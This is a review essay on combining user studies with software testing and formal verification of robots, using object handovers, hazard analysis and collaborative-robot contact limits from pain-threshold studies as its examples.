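# Combining user studies with testing and verification of robots and autonomous systems

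## What system tests and user studies each measure

Robots and other autonomous systems increasingly work around people, passing tools to mechanics, carrying plates in restaurants and driving among pedestrians. Two research communities examine whether these machines work as they should. Engineers in software testing and formal verification study what the machine does. Researchers in human-robot interaction, which draws on psychology and design as well as robotics, study how people use the machine and what they think of it. Proposals to combine the two approaches go back at least to 2013, when *Can you trust your robotic assistant?* (Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues) proposed using mathematical proof, simulation and user evaluation together to show that robot assistants are safe and trustworthy.

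### One task, two sets of questions

A robot handing an object to a person is a simple example of how system tests and user studies differ. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) treats this task as a joint action of a giver and a receiver, in two phases. In the pre-handover phase, the giver grasps the object, carries it to the receiver and signals the intention to pass it through gaze, posture or speech. The physical handover starts when the receiver's hand first touches the object and ends when the giver has let go completely. The receiver usually wants to do something with the object, such as turn a key or cut paper, so how it arrives matters as well as whether it does.

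An engineer can test a good deal of this with nobody in the room. Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026), in *R2HandoverSim*, put a simulated robot arm through five yes-or-no checks:

- The arm has a collision-free path to the handover position.
- The object arrives near the hand. More exactly, some part of it enters a sphere of 10 cm radius, centred 12 cm out from the palm.
- The object is narrow enough for the gripper, which opens to 85 mm.
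- The gripper's fingers leave free the part of the object that the receiver needs to hold.
- The arm never touches the hand on the way.

This test uses a motionless model of a hand in place of a person because, according to Zhang and colleagues, real receivers adapt to what the robot does, which is difficult to simulate.

User studies of robot-to-human handovers focus on the person receiving the object. In *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022), participants rated ten statements on a seven-point scale, including "I felt safe during the handover" and others about trust, fluency and whether they understood the robot's goals. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) adds a measure of what people did. Raters who didn't know which control method the robot had used watched videos of the handovers and sorted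 them by how much the person had to adjust before using the object: not at all, a little, a lot, or so much that the handover had failed.

The five geometric checks do not measure whether a person felt safe, and participants cannot tell the researcher what the arm would have done if the hand had been 20 cm further left.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, define verification as the process of determining whether a system meets its requirements. Validation is the check that the system serves its users in the setting where they will use it. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2022), in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, give the usual short version, that validation concerns whether engineers built the right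 system and verification whether they built it correctly. The IEEE, the international engineering body, covers both in one standard, numbered 1012. A NASA software handbook extends the check to the requirements themselves, which should be complete, testable and consistent with users' needs and expectations.

Deciding when a robot should release an object to a person shows how system tests and user studies are connected. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) requires the robot to let go only when the person has a firm grasp, and to ignore incidental touches. Verifying this requires a definition of a firm grasp that a force sensor in the robot's wrist can detect. Earlier systems often used an upward pull on the object, but a hand that brushes the object from below produces the same reading. Li and colleagues instead have the robot make small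 probing movements up and down. They count a grasp as firm if the hand can bear half the object's weight and push back with half a newton in either direction, values they tried out beforehand with four people.

With that definition in place, verifying the release software is an engineering problem. Checking whether the definition suits the people who will receive the objects is validation. Someone with a weak grip might never bear half the weight of a full bottle, and the robot would then never let go, while still meeting its requirement. The upward pull and the half-newton push each rest on an assumption about people, meaning a statement about human behaviour that a test result or proof depends on.

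### How engineers check the machine

Model checking automatically examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model. For a robot handing someone a cup, the engineer describes the robot and the person as a set of states (hand away, hand touching, hand gripping; gripper closed, gripper open) with rules for moving between them, and writes the requirement as a logical formula. The program either confirms that the formula holds in every possible run or gives a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. A counterexample might be a run in which the person touches the cup, the sensor misreads the touch as a grip, and the gripper opens. A probabilistic model checker computes how likely such a run is. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) used one on a handover by a humanoid robot, BERT 2, in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*.

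In simulation-based testing, engineers run the robot's software in a virtual world on many chosen inputs and check each run. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) splits a test case into four elements, which apply directly to the handover. The precondition is the starting state, in which the robot holds a full cup at chest height. The test input is a virtual hand that enters from the left and touches the cup without closing. The expected outcome is that the gripper stays shut. The postcondition is the state afterwards, with the cup still in the gripper and a log to confirm it.

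A test oracle decides whether the robot passed a test. It can be a rule, a program or a person. In simulation, it is often a small program that checks for violations of a condition such as "if the gripper opens, the hand has a firm grasp". A run in which the gripper never opens satisfies this condition without testing it. This is one reason engineers also measure coverage, which is how much of the code, the requirements or the possible situations a set of tests has exercised. Handover tests that use only right hands and upright cups cover few of the possible situations, even if they run every line of the code.

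Runtime monitoring applies the same kind of check during real handovers. A monitor runs alongside the robot and raises an alarm when a condition fails, so that the robot can stop or switch to a safe mode. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect when the system no longer meets a requirement but cannot determine what the robot should do next. If the force sensor fails while a person is pulling on a knife, holding on and letting go may both be dangerous, and engineers have to design and verify the fallback separately.

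### Realism against coverage

Webster and colleagues arrange the methods along a line from thorough to realistic. A model checker examines its entire model, but the model reduces a person to a handful of states and leaves out most of the physics. A simulator adds weight, motion and the robot's actual code, but it covers only a sample of the possibilities. Experiments with a real robot are the most realistic, but researchers can run the fewest of them because they require volunteers, equipment, safety assessments and time, and some situations would be unethical to stage. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar ranking, with synthesis at the most exhaustive end. In synthesis, a program generates the robot's controller directly from the specification.

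A handover can vary in too many ways to test every combination with volunteers. Ten objects, two hands, five hand positions, four kinds of grip, three gaze directions and ten delays before the person reaches out give 12,000 combinations. At one minute each, testing them all once would take 200 hours, with only one person in each combination. A model checker can cover all of them, along with every order of events that the model allows, if someone first specifies what the person may do. The proof holds only for that description, so it gives no assurance about handovers in which real receivers do something else, such as changing hands halfway.

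The choice of method also limits which requirements engineers can state. They can write "The hand moves slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person" as a formula without losing much, but not "The person is satisfied with the handover". Webster and colleagues note that such subjective requirements are hard to write even as program code. Plain-language requirements can cover more, but two experimenters may read them differently.

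### How researchers study the people

In a user study, people use or encounter a system while researchers record their behaviour, performance or judgement. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers change one thing and keep the rest as constant as they can. For example, a robot that hands objects to people might turn its head towards the receiver in half of the handovers, while the researchers time how soon the person reaches out. If every participant tries both versions, differences between individuals matter less, but practice on one version carries over to the next, so researchers vary the order. If each participant tries only one version, researchers should assign the version at random.

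A field study takes place where people would use the robot, such as a workshop or hospital ward, with interruptions and far less control over events than in a laboratory. A laboratory study with a real robot is therefore only partly realistic. Chur and colleagues make the same distinction for engineering tests, between real-world testing in general and field-based testing in the robot's intended environment.

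Researchers use questionnaires, which are fixed sets of questions or statements, in either kind of study. Questionnaires capture things that the robot's sensors don't register, such as how safe people feel. They don't measure physical safety, because people can feel safe next to an arm that is moving too fast. As a second measure of how safe people feel, researchers can record participants' heart rates or how close they stand to the robot.

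In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden operator does some or all of the robot's work while participants believe the robot is acting by itself. Researchers can then learn how people respond to a skill that nobody has yet programmed. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) uses a related design, comparing handovers by an autonomous robot with handovers under human remote control and asking participants to guess which they experienced. The operator's share of the work provides evidence about people, but not about the software that will later replace the operator. In the BERT 2 trials, for instance, an operator pressed a key to pass on what participants said, so the trials did not test speech recognition.

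### Three roles for a person in a test

In a test, a person can supply inputs, be part of the system under test, or judge the result.

As a source of inputs, the person supplies the pulls, glances and words that the robot must respond to. Kress-Gazit and colleagues connect this role with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that a system behaves correctly as long as its inputs satisfy a stated condition. If an input breaks the condition, the guarantee no longer holds. An engineer can replace the person with a human model, which is a mathematical or programmed description of what a person may do. The motionless hand in R2HandoverSim is about the simplest possible human model.

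When a person is part of the system under test, the test evaluates the person and the robot together. Whether a cup ends up in the receiver's hand, ready to drink from, depends on both of them and on how each adjusts to the other over time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of operators who grow less cautious as a machine becomes familiar. A result from the first ten handovers may therefore not hold for the thousandth. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes methods for measuring teams of people and machines, but describes the department's own measures for them as not yet comprehensive or mature.

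Participants who fill in a questionnaire and raters who sort the videos both act as test oracles, because they judge the handover. Engineers also rely on human judges in acceptance tests, the last level of testing, which Chur and colleagues describe as needing confirmation from users or customers.

A participant may act as both the robot's partner and its judge within a minute, so the records of the two roles need separating afterwards. For example, a robot handing over a cup may stop too far away, and the person may lean forward to take it and then give the handover top marks. The handover succeeded and the participant was satisfied, but the robot failed its reach requirement, and someone in a wheelchair might not have been able to take the cup. A study that logs only success and satisfaction will miss this fault. A test that keeps the receiving hand in a fixed position will catch it, but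 won't show that most people compensate for it without complaint.

### The information a person acts on

People in a handover respond both to the moving arm and to information sources, meaning anything a person relies on to decide what to do, such as a display, an alarm, a robot's speech or a chatbot's answer. *Intent-Handover* (2025) divides a robot-to-person handover trial into five stages, and the first, before the robot grasps anything, is the communication of intent. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021), a person hands an object to the robot, and a display shows the person the robot's estimate of the object's position and its planned grasp, overlaid on the real scene. Participants answer questions about how well they understood the robot's goals and how mentally demanding they found the task.

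Tests should include what the robot tells a person, because errors in that information can affect the robot through the person's actions. For example, a robot might announce "ready" two seconds before its force sensor is ready. The person pulls at once, the gripper holds, the person lets go in surprise, and the gripper then opens because of the reading from the earlier pull. Testing the release software with well-timed pulls and checking separately that the speech module produces a clear, correct sentence would both miss this failure, because it depends on the timing between the two and on how the person responds to the word. To find it, the tester has to vary the announcement, including its delays and possible mistakes, from run to run.

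### The order of work

Webster and colleagues don't prescribe an order for the methods, because engineers often return to one method after an unexpected result from another. In their study, they began with model checking and simulation to learn what they could before paying for physical experiments. For the same reason, a joint study could follow the sequence below, which uses the release of the cup as an example.

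1. State the assumptions about people: receivers pull within some number of seconds, and a firm grasp resists movement both up and down.
2. Model the person, with those assumptions as rules or probabilities, and check the release requirement against every run of the model.
3. Simulate the handover with the robot's real code and a simulated person, including hands that arrive late, slip or only brush the cup.
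4. Run trials with people, and record what they do as well as how they rate it.
5. Compare the results for the same requirement. Where they disagree, the fault may lie in a model, in the wording of the requirement or in a tool, and engineers revise and repeat until they can explain the difference. Webster and colleagues call this corroborative verification and validation.
6. Monitor the robot after release, to find out whether receivers still pull, grip and wait as the assumptions say.

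## How little the human side has been tested, and why

Literature reviews give a rough measure of how often people take part in robot testing. Two large reviews come from software engineering, and a third covers human-robot interaction.

### People in the testing literature

Araujo and colleagues started with 10,735 studies, cut them to 1,247 by title, and kept 195 to classify in detail after reading the abstracts. Their stated interests included how a robot's computer systems interact with human users, but their search had no term for users, interaction or usability. The search combined names for machines, such as "robot", "swarm" and "driverless", with names for methods, such as "testing", "simulation" and "model checking". A paper that called its trial with volunteers a "user study" or an "evaluation" would match only if it also used a method word.

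They also excluded systems under human control, such as remotely piloted drones, although engineers do consult people about these machines. For remotely controlled robots, *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* lists asking operators what they think of the system as one way to validate it, alongside physical testing, simulation and formal verification.

Araujo and colleagues coded 195 papers from a decade of robot testing by the system tested, the technique, models, tools and measures used, and the kind of case study. None of these categories records whether a person took part, so the coding doesn't show how many of the studies involved volunteers. In their summary, they report models of time, knowledge, probability and continuous motion. Some papers describe the system by its beliefs, desires and intentions, a format that could also be used to describe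 a person. But they mention no models of human behaviour or of the information a robot gives people.

Chur and colleagues provide finer counts. They reduced 21,068 search results to 198 papers and added 49 by hand, for a total of 247. Simulation accounts for 43 papers and real-world testing in general for 13. Another 41 concern testing in the field, so researchers take robots out of the simulator more often than the figure of 13 suggests. Acceptance tests account for six. Under usability testing, Chur and colleagues cite three works, about 1% of the total:

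- a study of a screen interface through which a person takes remote control of a service robot when something unusual happens;
- guidelines for planning usability tests of robots, including whom to recruit, how many people and for how long;
- a set of usability criteria for robots that help older people move, based on interviews and measurements.

Users or customers should make the final decision in acceptance tests, but most of the examples that Chur and colleagues describe automate the process. One project turns business requirements into scenarios that a computer can run. Another checks acceptance criteria in simulation. A third tested unmanned ground vehicles with an automated procedure on the customer's behalf and found numerous failures. These tests can find real faults, but they compare the robot with a written account of the customer's wishes, which may not match what the customer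 wants.

The figure of three usability works probably understates how much of the research involved people. The counts for the different headings add up to almost exactly the number of papers, so each paper seems to appear under only one heading, and a field test that ended with a questionnaire would count only as a field test. People also appear under other headings, for example in work on the performance of human-robot teams and in a simulation method that searches for unexpected human movements that lead to accidents. The sorting also required judgement. Two reviewers who independently screened the same 60 papers by title agreed on only half of them. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would still be a small share of the 247.

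Research plans show similar priorities. Leahy and colleagues name users and bystanders among the new stakeholders that requirements for autonomous systems must cover, but they deliberately limit their roadmap to verification and leave out validation. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) describes the verification project within a £33 million British research programme. One of the project's case studies is a robot arm that helps people get dressed, a task in which the person moves as much as the machine. The project had already produced specification languages, proof tools and monitoring algorithms, but the team listed the formal modelling of human behaviour as future work.

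### Papers that contain both kinds of study

Research on human-robot interaction looks very different. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 papers on robots that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of these, 58 report laboratory experiments, 17 report field deployments and 70 use questionnaires. A technical evaluation appears in 52, and 14 use simulation.

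Comparing the lists of papers under each method shows that more than half, 46 of 86, have both a technical evaluation and a study with people. The study with people includes a laboratory experiment in 39 of them and is only a field deployment in the other seven. Nine of the 46 also use simulation.

This overlap is partly a result of how the reviewers chose the papers. Wang and colleagues left out purely technical work, and 81 of the 311 papers they rejected after a full reading had no substantial interaction with people or no user evaluation. The figure of 46 therefore reflects how often researchers who study people also measure the machine, and it can't be used to estimate how often engineers who test machines also study people. The coding of methods was also among the least consistent parts of the review. Agreement between coders averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement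 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A paper can also include both a technical evaluation and a user study without connecting them. The technical evaluation might measure how long the robot takes to answer or how often its generated code runs without errors, while the user study measures enjoyment, perceived intelligence or mental workload. Suppose a robot answers in two seconds on average, and volunteers rate it highly. If it sometimes takes eight seconds, neither result shows what people do during the longer wait.

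To connect the two, the researchers could reproduce the longest delays from the technical evaluation in the trial. If volunteers then repeated the question, the researchers could add repeated questions to the technical tests to see whether the robot answers twice or loses its place. Wang and colleagues recorded which methods each paper used, but not whether the results of one method changed the other, so the 46 papers are closer to an upper limit on joint work in this sample than an exact count.

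### Cost, danger and ethics approval

The most obvious explanation for the gap is cost, which practitioners do complain about. For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) interviewed 12 people at 11 companies and institutions, then excluded two whose work did not involve robotics software. They identified 12 testing practices, including field tests, simulation, replaying recorded data and regression testing (rerunning old tests after each software change). None of these practices is a user study. The interviews are now six years old, and a sample this small can show which practices exist but not how common they are.

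At one autonomous-vehicle company, the test team received tens to hundreds of requests a day and had too few vehicles and too little time to meet them. Another interviewee recalled a robot arm moving unexpectedly and hitting a tester's knee. But an engineer at a start-up in the cleaning sector found that paying an intern to test the robot by hand cost less than building a camera system to test it automatically.

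Volunteers from outside the company cost more than an intern, but the 58 laboratory experiments in Wang and colleagues' review show that research groups do pay for them. Cost better explains why trials with people are small than why engineering teams run none.

There is less evidence about ethics approval. Afzal and colleagues do not include it among the nine challenges they identified from their interviews, possibly because teams that don't run user studies rarely have to apply for it. It matters more in research with vulnerable people. Wang and colleagues warn that such users can become emotionally dependent on a robot, and that suddenly taking it away can do them significant harm. This risk makes long studies particularly hard to justify, although they are the ones that could show how people's behaviour changes.

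### Differences between people, and changes over time

Engineers also find people hard to predict. The engineer from the cleaning start-up told Afzal and colleagues, "It's hard to imagine what stupid things some [users] are going to do". Chur and colleagues report that it is often infeasible to model the behaviour of people such as pedestrians in simulation.

Researchers who run user studies usually handle differences between people by averaging over a group, but safety engineers are often more interested in the rare reactions that the average hides. Suppose one person in 50 grabs a robot's arm when it stops suddenly. A trial with 20 randomly chosen people has about a 67% chance of including nobody who does this. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 149 people, and changing how the robot stops might mean running the trial again. Variability therefore adds to the cost of testing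 with people, and it helps to explain why a user study large enough to compare two designs may be far too small to serve as a safety test.

People also change as they get used to a robot. Wang and colleagues found that most evidence comes from "snapshot" observations, and that short deployments miss how people's trust and their roles alongside the robot develop. Their review does include a three-year study with people living with dementia. During that study, control of the robot passed from a hidden operator to a language model, which makes it harder to attribute changes in people's behaviour to time alone.

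These changes also conflict with regression testing. One team in the interviews ran its regression tests every night. A volunteer who took part last month already knows the robot, and a new volunteer is a different person, so a trial with people can't be repeated the way a software test can.

Engineers often get around poor repeatability by recording sensor data in the field and replaying it to the robot later. Afzal and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the robot and its surroundings respond to each other. If a software change makes the robot stop earlier, a recorded pedestrian will still follow the old path, although a real one might have walked on or stopped as well.

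Poor repeatability is also a problem in tests without people. Chur and colleagues note that small differences in hardware can make two copies of the same robot behave differently, and that the same simulation can produce different results on different computers. Researchers have still published dozens of papers on field testing, so poor repeatability alone is a weak explanation for leaving people out of tests.

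### No agreed definition of a failed interaction

Every test needs an oracle, and for interactions with people there is often no agreed one. Even a robot's own movements can be hard to judge. Afzal and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops 5 cm from its destination, which might be a success or a fault. One of their interviewees found it difficult to tell bad behaviour from behaviour that was correct but strange. Judging behaviour is harder still when people are nearby, and Chur and colleagues list the correct way to behave around pedestrians as unresolved. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect "reasonable" behaviour from one another but find it very difficult to write down as requirements for a machine.

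Suppose a delivery robot meets someone in a narrow corridor. Each stops and waits for the other to move, then both start at the same moment and stop again. After ten seconds the person turns round and takes another route. The robot passes every check because it avoided a collision, kept to its speed limit and delivered its package on time, but the person would probably call the encounter a failure.

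User researchers have many measures for an encounter like this but apply them inconsistently. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 31 papers assess usability. Some use a standard questionnaire, while others include usability in a general interview, and the reviewers at first disagreed about how to code such papers. Safety appears in 24 papers, some of which also assess usability, and often means how safe people felt. Such scores help compare two versions of a robot, but an engineer also needs a threshold below which the robot has failed, and must be able to defend it to whoever approves the robot.

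Every method needs a definition of failure. Without one, an engineer can't write a formula for a model checker, program a simulator to flag bad runs, or decide in advance what trial result would count against the robot. The problem also affects tests of the machine alone. Araujo and colleagues found that many of the 195 papers they reviewed lacked any rigorous measure of how effective or complete a testing technique was. Because the field is still working out how to judge tests of the machine, it offers little guidance on judging tests of the machine and a person together.

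### Separate training, venues and vocabulary

People who test robots seldom have training in studying users. Afzal and colleagues' interviewees had backgrounds in software, electrical and mechanical engineering, computer science, mathematics and physics. None listed psychology, design or human factors, the study of how people work with machines. When Araujo and colleagues looked for experts to check their search terms, they found 31 in verification and validation and five in human factors.

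The two groups also publish in different places. The largest share of the papers in Wang and colleagues' review comes from two conferences, one on human-robot interaction and the other on human-computer interaction. Wang and colleagues found 77 of their 86 papers in the digital libraries of the ACM and the IEEE, professional bodies for computing and engineering. Araujo and colleagues searched the same libraries for papers from earlier years. Both literatures are therefore easy to reach, but the search terms hardly overlap. Wang and colleagues searched for "human-robot interaction" and similar phrases, with no term for testing or verification. Someone who uses only one set of terms could easily miss most of the other group's work.

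This evidence shows that the communities are separate, but not that their separation caused the gap. The interviews suggest another cause, that many robotics teams place little value on testing of any kind. One developer said the biggest bottleneck was "developers not wanting to do it", and two other interviewees said that sponsors and clients pressed them to deliver quickly and discouraged spending time on tests. A team that has to argue for time to test its own code is unlikely to get several weeks for a study with volunteers.

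### Industries that already test people with machines

Regulators of medical devices and airliners have long expected manufacturers to show that the intended users can operate the equipment safely. Researchers have also studied drivers of automated cars extensively. A student review at Delft University of Technology by Gürses (2020) covers 340 papers on the interfaces between automated cars and their drivers. That number shows research activity, not a legal duty. Comparing it with the three usability works that Chur and colleagues found would overstate the contrast, because the two searches were different.

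Aviation, medicine and the car industry run tests with people despite facing most of the same obstacles as robotics. Their volunteers cost money, pilots and nurses differ from one another, drivers grow used to automation, and no two sessions are identical. These difficulties are therefore not enough to prevent such tests, and the shortage of them in robotics is mainly a gap in the field's research and methods.

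Areas of robotics differ in whether anyone can demand evidence of testing. In 2020, Afzal and colleagues found that most had no mandatory certification. One interviewee, the technical head of a start-up, had done no testing for certification because nobody required it. Another wanted a standard process for assessing a robot but didn't have one. Without a requirement, a company that runs trials with people bears the cost itself and may reach the market later than a competitor that doesn't.

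Robot makers could borrow much of these industries' procedure, but not all of it. An airline pilot is licensed, has trained on the specific type of aircraft and works with a known set of controls. But a restaurant robot has to operate around children, people carrying trays and customers who have never seen one, none of whom have agreed to follow instructions. Someone has to specify which people the robot must handle and what they might do before its maker can choose volunteers or set the pass criteria.

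## Turning observations of people into requirements and assumptions

A robot's maker can work out what people might do by observing the task, breaking it into steps and asking what could go wrong at each one. The maker then lists what the robot must do for people (the requirements) and what the design relies on being true of them (the assumptions).

### From a task to a list of hazards

Human-factors specialists often start with a hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal into tasks and subtasks and records who does each one, with what equipment and in how much time. *Toward a Human-Centered UML for Risk Analysis* (Guiochet, Motet and colleagues, 2004), which discusses a robot for remote ultrasound scans, divides "prepare patient" into positioning the patient, applying the gel, informing the patient and monitoring them. An operator could forget any of these subtasks or do them in the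 wrong order, and a single "prepare patient" entry would not show those possible errors.

The next step is to look for departures from the normal course of the task. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the process industries have used since the 1970s. Analysts combine each property of a process with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". In a chemical plant, combining "more" with "temperature" prompts them to ask what happens if the mixture gets too hot. Guiochet applies the guide words to diagrams of what a person and a robot do together, drawn in UML, a standard graphical notation in software engineering.

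One of Guiochet's examples is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps people in elderly care centres to stand up, walk and sit down. The description of standing up contains nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, which gives 54 possible deviations. They include the following:

- "The robot is in front of the patient" combined with "no" describes a patient who tries to stand while the walker is out of position. The patient may strain and fall.
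- "Battery charge is sufficient" combined with "no" describes a walker that starts lifting and then stops. The patient will most probably drop back onto the seat, but could lose their balance.
- The same condition combined with "other than" describes a charged walker that reads its battery as low and refuses to start. The patient is confused but unhurt.

Other guide words apply to the signals that pass between person and robot by touch, voice, gesture or control panel. A signal can come early, late, in the wrong order or not at all. For example, a patient's pull on the handles is an "early" signal if the walker is not yet ready.

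Analysts also need to consider foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Someone might hang a heavy bag on the walker or lean on it to reach a shelf. Guide words help less here because they start from the intended task, so watching people use similar equipment matters more. Risk assessment under ISO 10218-2, the international safety standard for industrial robot installations, covers foreseeable misuse as well as hazards in normal operation, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh.

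The analysts then rate each deviation by the severity of its worst outcome. Guiochet usually leaves out likelihood because the information is too complex or impossible to get this early in a project. This is a weakness, because rating by severity alone gives low priority to small problems that happen every day. For example, frequent false alarms, which are on the MIRAS hazard list, hurt nobody directly but could lead nurses to ignore real alarms.

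The method takes fairly little effort. In each of three robot projects, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month. For MIRAS, a conventional workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts had found six hazards. Analysis with the guide words found the same six and ten more, including a walker that gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This comparison doesn't reveal how many hazards both methods missed. The results also depend on the analyst. In two projects with similar industrial robots, one analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 589 of 1,397 deviations in the signals, and another for only 87 of 2,196. Guiochet also notes that the diagrams leave out surroundings such as lighting, so a task that is safe by day may need a second analysis for the night shift.

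### Requirement or assumption

Guiochet's method produces lists of hazards, safety recommendations and the hypotheses the analyst had to make along the way. Doctors, robotics engineers or other experts then have to confirm the hypotheses. The recommendations can become requirements, and many of the hypotheses are assumptions about people.

Engineers can often choose whether to treat a condition as an assumption or a requirement. For example, "The patient holds both handles" is one of the nine conditions for standing up. They could keep it as an assumption and ask carers to remind patients, or they could require the walker to detect a released handle and stop lifting without tipping the patient. The choice should depend on how often people let go and what happens when they do. Frail patients may let go because they feel unsteady, so the assumption is likely to fail just when a fall is most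 likely. The requirement is therefore the better choice for them.

Each remaining assumption needs a record of the data behind it. "Receivers pull within three seconds" means little without the number of people observed, their ages and experience, the robot's speed and the place. The definition of a firm grasp in the first section came from tests with four people. The record should also include what happens if the assumption is false, so that engineers can test the most dangerous and least supported assumptions first. The wording must also be precise enough to program; in one handover test, engineers miscoded the condition "the human is ready".

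### What a proof takes for granted

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes the link between assumptions and requirements exact. Engineers write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, where M is the model of the robot, A is the assumption about its inputs and G is the guarantee. This means that M satisfies G in every run in which the person's behaviour satisfies A.

Suppose assumption A is that a person who grips a cup holds it for at least half a second, and guarantee G is that the cup never falls. If the gripper always opens fully within 0.3 seconds of the person's grip, the person is still holding the cup when the robot lets go. If someone lets go after 0.2 seconds, A is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

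The proof establishes "if A, then G", which is true whenever A is false. An assumption that no real person satisfies therefore makes any guarantee provable. Engineers can avoid this by checking that A allows the behaviour they have observed. A weaker assumption, such as a grip of only 0.35 seconds, covers more people and makes the proof more useful, but leaves less time for the gripper to open.

If the model of the robot is accurate, the proof also shows that G is at least as probable as A, so researchers can put a lower bound on the probability of G by observing people. To be 95% confident that A holds in at least 99% of handovers, they would need to observe 299 independent handovers with no violations. Thirty handovers by each of ten people would not be enough, because one person's handovers resemble each other and so are not independent.

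The robot's behaviour can also change whether A holds. People who keep their grip when the arm moves slowly may snatch their hand away when it moves fast, so engineers who speed up the arm need new observations even if the release software stays the same. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that making assumptions explicit helps designers see where a guarantee ends and build systems that degrade gracefully beyond that point. Engineers can monitor some assumptions while the robot is in use. For example, a robot that detects early enough that the person has lost their grip might close its gripper again.

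### From pain measurements to a contact limit

The contact limits for collaborative robots are a rare case of engineers testing against numbers that came from a study of people. These robots share a workspace with factory staff. In one mode, power and force limiting, they usually work without safety fences, so contact can occur, as the machine-safety company IBF Solutions notes. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on the force and pressure of this contact for 29 places on the body.

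Some of these limits come from a University of Mainz experiment funded by the German social accident insurance body, DGUV. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the body with steadily increasing force, and the volunteers pushed a button when the pressure became painful. The researchers tested all 29 places on the body in three rounds.

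Pain thresholds differed widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, but a tenth of people felt pain at 9 newtons or less and another tenth only at 26 or more. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, and the middle 80% of people had thresholds between 35 and 102. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

A standard needs one number from such a range. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the standards committee selected pressure values from the distribution. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues identify these values as the 75th percentile in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022). About three-quarters of the people tested had a pain threshold at or below the chosen value, so a contact that just reaches the limit would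 hurt most of them. Behrens and colleagues nevertheless describe the purpose of the specification as keeping contact below the onset of pain.

The limit makes more sense as protection against injury. The Mainz researchers recorded only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, and Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the pain limit. Before the specification appeared, KAN (2014), a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, had objected to grading injury severity by pain. It wanted standards to use the physical stress that causes the pain instead.

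### How far the numbers hold up

The Mainz data cover only contact in which a fairly narrow part of the robot clamps the body. The committee estimated the limits for blunt surfaces and sudden impacts from published literature and treated them as preliminary. To replace them, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people, using a similar plunger for clamping and a pendulum for impacts. They did not test the neck muscle, because physicians feared injury to the nerves beneath it, and instead estimated its limits from those for the temple.

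Eleven of the 112 participants formed a control group that repeated the Mainz clamping test with the same shape of plunger. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as the control group's. The largest gap was at the abdomen, where the Mainz pressure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and the control group's was 49. Behrens and colleagues point out that this Mainz pressure is inconsistent with the Mainz force, because 335 newtons per square centimetre on soft tissue should mean a total force of about 335 newtons, but the reported force was 36.

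Eleven people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but their results were much closer to those from an earlier study of 90 men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) also found that pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066. The original limits for clamping may therefore be too high, even as estimates of the 75th percentile.

Any replacement also depends on who works with the robot. Behrens and colleagues model the share of people whose pain threshold is at or below a value *y* as

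F(y, x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α)),

where *x* is the proportion of men in the group, β₁ measures the difference between the sexes, and β₀ and α set the position and spread of the curve. To get a limit, they set F to 0.75 and solve for *y*. For a knock on the kneecap from a fairly narrow surface, β₁ is 0.67, so the thresholds in an all-male group are about twice those in an all-female group (e^0.67 ≈ 1.95). Their proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male wherever they found a relevant difference. A factory that employs mostly women would need lower ones.

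The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes the requirements for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Its second part, reproduced for Britain in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), places contact within the risk assessment of the whole installation and has a separate clause on contacts between operators and moving parts. European countries have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

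The second part of the standard does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025), so it can't be used to decide how hard a restaurant robot may bump into a child. The volunteers were healthy adults of working age, and DGUV warns that the results do not readily transfer to sick people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) notes that the 29 places are small spots on the body, and pain thresholds can vary within a few centimetres.

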